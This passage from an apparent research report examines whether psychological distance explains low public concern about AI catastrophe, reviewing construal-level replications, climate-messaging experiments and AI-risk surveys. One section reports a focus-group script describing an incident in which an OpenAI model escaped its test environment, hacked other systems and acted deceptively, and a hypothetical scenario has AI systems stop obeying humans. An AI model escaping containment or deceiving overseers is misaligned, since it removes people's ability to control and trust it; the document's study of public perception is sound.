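The result for social distance was the largest of the four, but it was the opposite of what the theory predicts. People described the actions of someone similar to themselves more abstractly than those of someone dissimilar. A flaw in the Behavior Identification Form seems to explain this.

Before the project began, a reviewer suggested that the form's abstract answers might sound nicer than its concrete ones. The team asked about 600 people to rate both descriptions of each activity, and they rated the abstract one more positive by 0.75 standard deviations on average. A participant who liked the sound of Hannah may have wanted to describe her actions in a flattering way, which usually meant choosing the abstract answer.

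When Calderon and colleagues allowed for how positive the answers sounded, the effect of social distance vanished (d = 0.006). The effects of place and likelihood stayed near zero. The effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19, so the flaw may have masked part of a small but real effect. The increased effect is still about an eighth of the one Liberman and Trope reported.

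### How far the replication reaches

The project's main limit is that it used only one measure. The Behavior Identification Form covers the difference between why and how, but the theory also includes other kinds of abstraction, such as sorting things into broad categories or thinking about causes instead of effects. Distance might change those without changing people's answers on the form. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a commentary on the replication, also questions its design and measurement, and urges psychologists to ask how they should revise a theory as evidence builds up instead of declaring that it has passed or failed.

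Calderon and colleagues chose the Behavior Identification Form because it was the only one of five measures that worked as intended when they tested them on a computer by telling people outright to think abstractly or concretely. The instructions had a strong effect on its scores (1.42), so the form can detect a change in abstraction. They also left out perceptual tasks, such as identifying fragmented pictures, on Liberman's own advice. But they mention recent research suggesting that a modified version of the form may detect larger and more reliable effects of time.

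Two other projects suggest that weak results extend beyond the 78 laboratories. In 2021, Sánchez and colleagues, including Alison Ledgerwood, who had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, published a large experiment on distance in time. It found an effect in the predicted direction, but a much smaller one than earlier studies had reported. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of SIPS, a society for improving psychological research, describes an attempt to repeat 20 randomly chosen published studies. The team used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, with 6,513 people in all, and 19 of the 20 studies failed to replicate.

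The participants in the 78 laboratories had an average age of 21.6, and about 69% were women. Most laboratories rewarded them with course credit. No laboratory in Africa or South America contributed data. This narrow sample would matter more if the original experiments had used broader ones, but Fujita's participants were students too. The theory also describes a basic feature of human thinking, so it should hold for students as well as for anyone else.

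For AI catastrophe, the more serious limitation is that people had to imagine events like painting a room next year, which is familiar, harmless and not far off. Soderberg and colleagues found that effects grew as the gap between the near and far dates widened, so a catastrophe in 2040 might make people think more abstractly than a chore next year does. But the great majority of the studies of time they examined used gaps of a year or less. The pattern also comes from the same literature that seems to have overstated the effect, so it is weak support for the theory.

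### Which parts of the distance explanation this weakens

These results weaken the claim that people picture AI catastrophe abstractly because it is distant. If moving an event from tomorrow to next year barely changes how people describe it, there is little reason to expect that moving the forecast for AGI from 2040 to 2030 will make the danger seem much more concrete. The result for likelihood matters as much, since doubt could be a large part of why an AI catastrophe feels remote. An event with a 5% chance of happening felt far less real to people than one with a 95% chance, but they pictured both in almost the same way.

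The replication leaves open whether people see AI catastrophe as distant and whether abstract risks arouse less concern. People may well picture AI catastrophe abstractly for reasons unrelated to distance, for example because nothing like it has ever happened and most descriptions of it are vague. In that case, a campaigner who argued that it could happen sooner would not make the picture any less vague, but a detailed account of how people might lose control of AI could make it vivid, even if set in 2060. Experimenters could separate the effects of date and detail by varying them independently.

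Distance could also dull people's feelings about a risk directly, as the experiment with receding pictures suggested. Calderon and colleagues did not test this. They asked participants about their general mood, but the activities were mostly everyday chores, and nobody had to react to a threat.

Soderberg and colleagues also pooled studies of later effects on people's evaluations, predictions and behaviour, and found that these were medium-sized too. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small change in abstraction could produce them. Distance may affect judgement in some other way, or the later effects may also be inflated. Studies of how people respond to a real threat are a better guide than the Behavior Identification Form, and climate researchers have run many of them.

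## What did climate researchers find when they tested the distance explanation?

Researchers began studying psychological distance from climate change in earnest around 2010 and have since run dozens of surveys and experiments. People who feel closer to climate change tend to do somewhat more about it, but messages meant to make it feel closer have barely changed what people do. Most people also say that climate change is already close.

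### How distance became the standard explanation

Early surveys suggested that people in Britain and the United States expected climate change to harm other nations and future generations more than themselves. Many researchers concluded that if communicators described effects in people's own towns and lifetimes, people would find the danger easier to picture, worry about it more, and do more to prevent it. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, call this strategy "proximising" and point out that its supporters often didn't explain the psychology behind it.

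The advice became routine anyway. According to Climate Communications' *The Psychology of Climate Change*, the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes put distance first in a list of five barriers to engaging with the climate crisis. The Australian Psychological Society recommends drawing attention to local effects, such as more days of extreme heat in one's own town. A handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' expert body, warns that people see warming as remote from their daily lives. The environmental news site Grist reported that only 6% of the guides that recommended talking about local effects mentioned that the strategy lacked solid evidence.

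A misread paper may have helped the distance explanation spread. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) reported a survey of 1,822 people in Britain from early 2010. Just over half of the respondents expected climate change to affect their own area, but other authors had cited the paper more than 1,300 times by 2023, often as proof that people find climate change distant. The mistake is understandable, because Spence and colleagues began by calling climate change distant for many people and ended by recommending messages that reduce the distance.

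### Do people see climate change as distant?

In the most thorough check, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) gathered 27 opinion polls from around the world. According to a summary in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024), 12 of the polls showed consistent majorities who thought climate change was already happening or would happen within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. Even in the United States, where scepticism is common, more than 60% believed it would harm people in their country. As early as 1997, 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming had already begun.

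Answers about personal effects vary much more. In one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said that climate change was affecting their everyday lives. In a British poll, only 21% said it had already affected them significantly. The word "significantly" may explain part of that gap, since people who have only been uncomfortable in hot weather can still report some effect on everyday life.

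People can also see climate change as both a distant threat and a near one. In the British survey, 46% agreed that it would mostly affect developing countries, and 45% agreed that it would have a big impact on people like themselves. Those who agreed with the first statement were no more or less likely to agree with the second.

The evidence is less clear when people describe climate change in their own words. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) examined 84 studies, a few of which asked open questions. In one study, participants wrote ten statements about climate change, and many described it as very distant, most often geographically. In another, groups sorted and ranked pictures. They associated climate change most strongly with distant, abstract images, although pictures of local events stirred stronger feelings.

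A person might tell a pollster that climate change is already happening nearby and still think first of a polar bear. A weaker version of the distance explanation could therefore still be true, in which people know the damage is close but don't readily picture it that way. This might affect salience more than concern, because people answering open questions have to think of the issue without a prompt. But the polls are hard to reconcile with the usual version, in which people neglect climate change because they believe its effects are far away and in the future.

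### Do people who feel closer to it do more?

Spence and colleagues asked people how concerned they were about climate change and whether they were willing to greatly reduce their energy use to help tackle it. They estimated how each kind of distance related to these answers, controlling for the other kinds. In the table, a figure of −0.30 means people who scored one standard deviation higher on a belief scored, on average, 0.30 standard deviations lower on concern.

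| Belief about climate change | Relation to concern | Relation to readiness to save energy |
|---|---|---|
| It is uncertain or exaggerated | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| It is unlikely to have a big impact on people like me | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| It is unlikely to affect my local area | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Britain will not feel the effects until later | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| It will mostly affect developing countries | No clear relation | +0.08 |
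| It will mostly affect areas far from here | No clear relation | No clear relation |

Together these beliefs accounted for 54% of the variation in concern, but only 18% of the variation in readiness to save energy. The first figure is probably inflated, because some of the questions about distance are almost questions about concern. For example, the uncertainty scale included the statement "The seriousness of climate change is exaggerated," and people who agree with that are unlikely to say they are very concerned. Of the four beliefs that were related to concern, the one about time had the weakest relation, although time gets most of the attention in discussions of AI.

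People who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were slightly more prepared to save energy, which is the opposite of what the distance explanation predicts. Spence and colleagues suggest that thinking about distant places helps people act on their core values. Or some respondents may have felt a duty to those who will suffer most. The relationship is tiny and based on what people said they were prepared to do. But van Valkengoed and colleagues found other studies in which people who expected harm in faraway places were more supportive of climate action.

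The best overall estimate comes from *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, in which Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) combined 40 surveys of 36,305 people, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found a correlation of −0.24 between distance and climate action, so distance is associated with about 6% of the variation in what people do or say they will do. The correlation was stronger for mitigation, such as cutting emissions, than for adaptation, such as preparing for floods. Results also varied widely between studies. For instance, distance predicted people's support for personal environmental behaviour in the first of the two Australian surveys by Wang and colleagues, but not in the second.

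A correlation of this size could arise because distance holds people back, or because people who don't believe in climate change say it is far away. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2021), in *Construal-level theory and psychological distancing*, note that people who feel distant from climate change also tend to be sceptical that it exists, and suggest that the feeling of distance may express that scepticism. As an example of how reducing felt distance can fail to increase concern, they cite research finding that new parents become less environmentally minded, even though having a child should make the middle of the century feel closer. This may be because the child's immediate needs push other worries aside.

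### Does bringing climate change closer change anything?

Experiments can test whether distance itself affects action, but Brügger, Dessai and colleagues knew of only three when they reviewed the evidence in 2015. One compared descriptions of regional and national climate trends. Another used texts, maps and photographs of possible flooding, either in the British city where the study took place or in continental Europe. The nearer version did not increase support for tackling climate change in either experiment.

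The third experiment seemed more encouraging. People who saw a poster about a local threat, such as forest fires or a beetle infestation, became more willing to act than people who saw no poster, while a poster about rising sea levels worldwide had no clear effect. But the researchers never compared the two kinds of poster directly, so there may be no real difference between them. The local poster's effect may have been just large enough to detect, and the global poster's just too small.

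Construal-level theory gives a reason to expect results like these, because it predicts that distance changes which considerations people weigh. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues argue that focusing on what is near draws attention to the practical details of climate action, which are mostly costs, such as the price of a heat pump.

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) tested this account with two experiments in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*. People who focused on nearby climate change relied more on fear when they judged the risk and decided whether to support action, while those who focused on distant climate change relied more on their scepticism. A message about nearby climate change might therefore persuade people who are already frightened but not calmer people, and an average across both groups could hide the difference.

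However, distance changed the role of fear only when the researchers relied on participants' own reports of fear, not when they tried to induce it. People who report more fear of climate change probably differ from others in many ways, including their politics and knowledge, so the result may not be due to fear.

Other experimenters also struggled to confirm the theory. FORRT's *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, covers an experiment from a 2018 paper by Schuldt and colleagues, subtitled "On the limits of localizing climate change". When Yang and colleagues re-examined the question in 2020, people in both of their samples saw the near version as closer, but the team could not replicate an effect on how abstractly people thought about climate change. The catalogue records the outcome as mixed. Calderon and colleagues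 later found much the same with everyday activities.

In 2023, Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 30 experiments, and more than 80% of them did not find that stressing the nearness of climate change increased climate action or support for it. Such a count can mislead because a small experiment may miss a real effect. The 2026 meta-analysis by Langlais and colleagues avoids that problem by combining effect sizes. Across 34 experiments with 57,855 people, the average effect was a correlation of 0.03, equivalent to a d of about 0.06. This means the average person who had read or seen something that made climate change seem closer would score higher than about 52% of the comparison group.

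There are exceptions. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reports an online experiment in Germany in which people were less willing to take low-cost climate actions when the consequences were distant. Nearness may be most likely to influence actions like these, since few practical obstacles deter people from them. In exploratory analyses, Langlais and colleagues found that the effect on people's personal intentions could exceed a correlation of 0.10, or a d of about 0.2, under the best conditions. An effect of that size would be useful, but researchers who search for the best conditions after seeing the data will usually find some, and people often fail to carry out their intentions.

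### The 63-country experiment

Vlasceanu and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 59,440 people, and their results are the best evidence for making climate change feel closer. Their exercise for doing this drew on *The Future is Now* (Jones, Hine and Marks, 2017), which had reported that reducing distance raised concern and intentions to act.

Participants first read that humans are the main cause of climate change and that it already affects every region. They then read about two recent disasters in their part of the world, which for Americans were the 2021 heat wave and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Next they chose which aspects of life climate change affects from a list that included food, health and infrastructure, and learned that it affects all of them. Finally they described how the consequences would affect them, their families and their communities if those consequences were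 happening today. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

The 2.3-point gain in belief from this exercise looks small partly because belief was already about 86 out of 100. The gain was larger among people who were unsure. But it is hard to attribute the gain to distance. The belief measure included agreement that human activities are causing climate change, which participants in the distance group had just read as a statement of fact. No group read an equally informative account of disasters on another continent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nearness from the effect of learning about climate change.

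The distance exercise raised policy support mainly among people who already accepted climate change at least moderately, and did little for sceptics. The most effective approach overall, which raised support by 2.6 points, was to have people write a letter for a child to read as an adult in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* counts this as another success for reducing distance, because it connects people with a later generation. The letter does make that connection, but people also had to list their own efforts and say how they wanted to be remembered, and either task could increase support for climate policy without making the future feel any closer.

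The apparent fall in tree planting is the hardest result for the distance explanation to account for. Participants could scan up to eight pages of numbers, earning one tree per page. People who did the distance exercise seemed to complete fewer pages, and the length of the exercise may not fully explain why. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time the exercises took, five other approaches appeared to increase tree planting, but the distance exercise did not. They suggest that vivid reminders of climate damage may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

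The tree-planting result may not hold for other kinds of effort. In a separate experiment, 3,055 people in six countries could exert physical effort to reduce carbon emissions, and an intervention that reduced psychological distance made them work harder. Scanning numbers delays finishing the survey, while a short burst of physical effort may not, which would explain the different results without appealing to futility.

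### Are the measures and the messages good enough?

Some of the confusion comes from how researchers measure distance. Keller and colleagues found that more than half of the questionnaire studies they reviewed combined several kinds of distance into one score, though people can see something as close in one way and distant in another. In a study of children's questions about climate change, for example, the children placed present effects far away and future effects closer to home. Averaging the two answers would give a middling score that reflects neither belief.

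Several surveys also used ambiguous questions, such as whether the effects of climate change would be felt mostly nearby or mostly far away. A person who expects floods both in Bangladesh and on her own street would have to disagree with "mostly nearby", and the researchers would record her as seeing climate change as distant. Errors like this probably weaken the measured correlation between distance and action, so the true correlation could be stronger than −0.24.

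Keller and colleagues also identify a deeper mismatch, which is that surveys treat distance as a fairly stable belief, while experiments treat it as a passing state that a researcher can alter in one session. A person who has thought for ten years that climate change is somebody else's problem may briefly feel otherwise after reading a paragraph about a local flood. There is little reason to expect that feeling to have the same consequences as another person's long-standing belief that their local river will flood again.

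The main reply available to defenders of the distance explanation is that the messages are too brief and weak to test it. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *‘Going the distance’?* that experimenters often fail to reduce felt distance substantially. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues found that felt distance responded inconsistently to changes in whom climate change would affect and when. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that changed several kinds of distance at once had larger effects than those that changed only one, which gives the defenders some support.

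For a rough estimate of how much the reply could explain, suppose that the whole correlation of −0.24 were causal, so that bringing climate change one standard deviation closer raised action by 0.24 standard deviations. A weak message that brought it only a quarter of a standard deviation closer would then raise action by 0.06, which is what the pooled experiments found. The experiments therefore can't show that distance is irrelevant. But even a message that brought climate change a full standard deviation closer would raise action by only 0.24 standard deviations, slightly more than what psychologists call a small effect.

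It is also unclear whether stronger messages would work better. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues point out that some people care little about where they live but a great deal about the planet, so a local message might not move them. Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that some people treat climate change as distant to protect themselves from fear or guilt, or to agree with their political group. Emphasizing the danger could make them deny it outright.

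### How much of this applies to AI?

Research has found that most people see climate change as happening here and now, but the same may not be true of AI catastrophe. Climate change already causes damage that people can see, and scientists agree on its physical cause. Nobody has experienced even a small version of human extinction, and experts disagree about whether and how AI could cause it.

This difference could help campaigners. If most people already consider climate change close, messages can't make it seem much closer, whereas messages about AI might shift perceptions more. The climate evidence only partly supports this idea. Public awareness of climate change has grown over the years, so if high awareness weakened the messages, earlier experiments should have found larger effects. In 2026, Langlais and colleagues found no sign that effects varied with the year of data collection.

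The AI risk is also harder to present as near. A climate campaigner can point to a flooded high street, a smaller instance of a process that could do far worse later. Someone warning about AI can argue that catastrophe will come sooner, which is a disputed forecast, or describe present harms such as fraud and job losses. Those harms may worry people without making extinction seem any closer, because they don't obviously lead to it.

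Doubt about climate change had the strongest relation to low concern in the British survey. Researchers could reasonably regard much of that doubt as a mistake, since the scientific evidence for human-caused warming is overwhelming. But doubt about AI catastrophe may be a considered estimate of the risk, so if a survey counts it as psychological distance, a strong relation with low concern would not show that people are biased.

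As in climate research, a test of the distance explanation for AI needs messages that present the risk as near or far but are otherwise equally informative, and separate measures of belief, policy support and effort. Campaigners should also be careful about repeating that the public finds AI catastrophe remote. Van Valkengoed told Grist that hearing this about climate change could discourage people from acting, because they may conclude that nobody else cares.

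Ben Newell, a cognitive psychologist, argues in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) that campaigns should instead strengthen people's belief that they can act and that acting will help. For climate change, that partly means making it easier and cheaper to do familiar things such as driving less. Households have no equivalent routine for preventing an AI catastrophe. Most people could influence that risk only through politics, and in the 63-country experiment, making climate change feel closer increased support for policy mainly among people who already accepted that climate change was a problem.

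## Does presenting AI catastrophe as near raise concern?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having people read the same account of an AI catastrophe with only its date, location or victims changed. The closest experiment varied the date when AI would take people's jobs, and nearer dates generally didn't worry people more. In other studies, describing the danger has made people take AI catastrophe more seriously, but none of these studies isolated the effect of nearness.

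### Changing the date

Persuasion researchers have often tested the effect of nearness in time through temporal framing, in which a message stresses either the early or the late consequences of a behaviour. A leaflet against smoking, for example, might warn of breathlessness this month or of lung cancer in thirty years. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception* (2022), a meta-analysis of these experiments, found that messages about early consequences had a small advantage.

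| Outcome | Average correlation | Approximate d | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.07 | 0.13 | 6,808 |
| How risky people think something is | 0.10 | 0.20 | 977 |
| What people intend to do | 0.07 | 0.14 | 5,888 |
| Attitudes | No clear effect | | |
| What people actually do | No clear effect | | |

As in the climate experiments, presenting a risk as near had a clearer effect on how people saw it than on what they did about it. The effects were stronger when messages included specific times, so a warning about AI with a specific year, such as 2030, might work better than one with the word "soon".

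But breathlessness and cancer are different harms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. A warning about AI also differs from a leaflet about smoking because people can reject the forecast that dangerous AI will arrive, whereas few doubt that smoking causes both breathlessness and cancer.

In an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which said that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The texts described experts who expected machines to replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

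Earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three texts combined did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, so reading about the risk had some effect.

Menon and Zhang's experiment was large enough to make this result informative, though it could have missed a small benefit from the nearer dates. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.20, the meta-analysis's figure for perceived risk, about 94% of the time, but an effect of 0.13 only about 62% of the time.

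Oddly, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. As with the local and global climate posters, this doesn't prove that the distant date worried people more than the near ones. But Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. At the time of the survey, in March 2024, a reader might well have doubted that AI would replace teachers and nurses by 2026.

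If this explanation is right, an earlier date makes a risk seem closer in time but less likely, and the two effects can cancel out. The experiment did not measure how credible people found each forecast, so the explanation remains a guess. AI has advanced a great deal since the experiment, and a forecast for 2030 would probably sound more plausible now.

Some evidence suggests that presenting AI's impacts as near does raise concern. In 2023, Choi reported that people perceived greater risks from AI, though not greater benefits, when a message presented its impacts as near instead of distant. On average, temporal framing also affects perceived risk more than it affects other outcomes. People might respond differently to a date for catastrophe than to a date for job loss, since many workers have already formed a view about their own jobs but may never have considered when AI could threaten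 everyone's survival.

### Changing the place or the victims

No published experiment seems to have varied where a hypothetical AI catastrophe happens while keeping everything else the same. Extinction would affect every place, so researchers could vary only where the catastrophe starts, such as at a data centre in the participant's own state or at one overseas.

Changing where a catastrophe starts could change more than its distance. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups on AI risk, reports that conservatives were more afraid than liberals that a foreign power, especially China, would obtain chips and use them against the United States. An American might therefore find a catastrophe that starts in a Chinese laboratory more frightening than one that starts in California, even though it is further away. A fair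 test would need a distant country that participants have no strong feelings about, such as New Zealand.

Researchers also do not seem to have tested the effect of changing only how an AI catastrophe's victims are described. They could do this even for extinction, by telling some participants that AI would kill "humanity" and others that it would kill "you, your family and everyone you know". Comparing people alive today with future generations would be less useful, since it would also change the date. Ashkinaze and colleagues made risks feel closer with stories about participants' own lives, but the risks were science cuts and satellite attacks, not AI.

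### Reading about extinction

Most experiments on AI catastrophe have tested whether warnings change people's views at all. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three University of Zurich experiments, which tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does.

The researchers recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group saw headlines about present harms, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing consistent across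 topics.

Depending on the experiment, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
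|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

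The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the change was a modest 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. There was no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. Only the rated impact of those harms fell, and that fall narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that talk of extinction could still affect how institutions set their agendas and spend money, even if it doesn't distract individuals.

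In the third experiment, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and thought present harms were more likely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms, but these ratings measure what people believe about AI, not how much they worry. The likelihood question also covered only the next ten years, so anyone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 had to rate it unlikely.

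It is harder to explain why people rated the impact of catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, when human extinction would be far worse than biased software. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to show the difference. People may also have answered without picturing what extinction would involve, as we would expect if it felt distant to them, but the experiments did not test this.

A longer text can also change people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic and other major risks from AI, and the readers' views of AI shifted substantially. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI. Describing AI in human terms in these articles, such as saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference to readers' views.

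The alarming extracts warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and that time was running out. This urgency may have contributed to the shift, but so may anything else in the articles. To measure the effect of urgency, Hou and colleagues would have needed to test a version with the same facts but a distant deadline.

### Comparing extinction with other themes

Trippenbach and colleagues tested extinction against other AI risks, and it came last. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four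 randomly chosen messages.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest on average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract threats with no immediate personal stakes fail to mobilise the public.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own ranking doesn't fit that conclusion well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality or mental health, although far more Americans have personal experience of money trouble or depression than of such weapons. They suggest that worries about global security boosted the weapons messages. That is plausible, but it would mean something other than personal nearness affected the order.

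The themes also differ in ways other than distance. Most people think losing a job is more likely than extinction, and it is easier to imagine what a government might do about job loss. Extinction also reminds people of death, which Trippenbach and colleagues give as one reason it did poorly. One odd message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so poor wording could have lowered the result for existential risk in the same way.

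People had to choose between messages, so one of the six themes had to come last, even if all of them would have moved people to act. The study had no control group, and nobody had to sign or send anything. The jobs theme's lead may not translate into political action either, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their work but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy organisations (the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations), wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI. The survey can help a campaigner choose between topics, but it can't show whether people would worry more about extinction if they thought it was closer.

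### Making the danger seem real

Evidence that something similar has already happened may raise more concern than an early date for catastrophe. In July and August 2026, Engagious held two rounds of dial-test focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women. In a dial test, people typically turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen to a message.

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face hack, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect"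 and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

The hack made a catastrophe seem more likely without changing its possible date, place or victims. This suggests that likelihood matters more than the other kinds of distance, which would also fit the idea that people in the jobs experiment rejected the nearer dates as implausible. It isn't clear that the focus groups overcame a bias, though, because a real case of an AI system escaping human control is evidence about the risk and a good reason to become more worried.

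The comparison was also loosely controlled. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the scripts differed in other ways. For instance, the second script acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made it more persuasive.

Greater worry may not have made much difference to support for AI policies, since participants in the first round supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a required "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

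Internet searches provide weaker evidence that real events attract attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when the news covered suicides linked to AI. Those stories were about individual deaths, with no obvious connection to extinction, so the searches may reflect interest in protecting children from chatbots.

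### The Harvard event

A long discussion can change how likely people think a catastrophe is, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed.

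Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That increase looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, so a median of 50% means the 40–60% range and 70% means the next range up. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

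Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people less familiar with the topic, so warnings about AI may work best on those who have thought about it least. But the group of 15 was tiny, and all of them had chosen to attend an event about human extinction.

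The audience was very different from the general public. A typical attendee put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% to a similar question. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and those who left early may have been the least persuaded. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much people's answers would have changed after a talk arguing the opposite, or simply because they were asked twice. Some may have felt they ought to report more alarm after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study themselves.

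The survey included no questions about when a catastrophe might happen or how near it felt. The event may have made extinction seem more probable, but it provides little evidence about whether a nearer date would worry people more.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would use one scenario in which AI systems that run payments and electricity stop following human instructions, and people never regain control. Half of those who read it would be told that this happens around 2029, and half around 2059. The story would also vary whether the first failures occur in the reader's own city or a distant one, and whether the victims are "you, your family and everyone else" or "the human population". Combining these choices gives eight versions. A ninth group would read something unrelated, to show whether the story has any effect.

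The versions would also need to give the same likelihood. Every participant could read that experts put the chance of this event at 10%, and that if it happens, it will happen around the stated date. Some people would still find 2029 harder to believe than 2059, so the researchers should ask how likely the event seems as well as how near it feels. Without both questions, they couldn't tell whether the date had no effect or whether a nearer date made people both more worried and more sceptical, with the two effects cancelling out.

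The distance explanation is about priorities and action as well as worry. Besides measuring worry, the researchers could ask an open question about the country's most important problem and give people a chance to donate part of their payment. They should repeat the open question a few weeks later, because anyone who has just read about an AI catastrophe is likely to have AI in mind.

The experiment would have to be large, but it would be feasible. If a nearer date had an effect of 0.13, the average in the temporal-framing research, about 1,900 people across the eight versions would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were only 0.06, as in the climate experiments, the same chance would require about 8,700 people, still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

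The most useful participants would be voters who already think extinction from AI is likely but leave AI out of their top issues, since the distance explanation is mainly about them. A survey could identify them before they read the story. If the 2029 version led more of them to name AI as a leading problem than the 2059 version did, that would be good evidence that distance in time keeps AI low on their list.

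## When do people expect advanced AI, and do those who expect it soon worry more?

If AI catastrophe ranks low because it seems far off in time, most people should expect advanced AI to be a long way off, and those who expect it soon should worry more. Surveys since 2017 have often found that Americans expect advanced AI quite soon, though the dates they give depend heavily on the question. Researchers have barely studied whether people who expect it sooner worry more, so that is much less clear.

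### Early surveys found short timelines

*High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes a July 2017 pilot survey of Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The median estimated chance of "computer systems that can operate with the intelligence of an average human being" was 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. A straight line between the first two figures reaches 50% in about 2030, sooner than AI experts projected at the time. Mechanical Turk workers may be more comfortable with technology than most people, so this is weak evidence about the whole public.

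The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey used nationally representative samples, once in 2021 and twice in 2023. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median American expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in five. Counting from 2023, that would be 2025 for AGI and 2028 for the other two.

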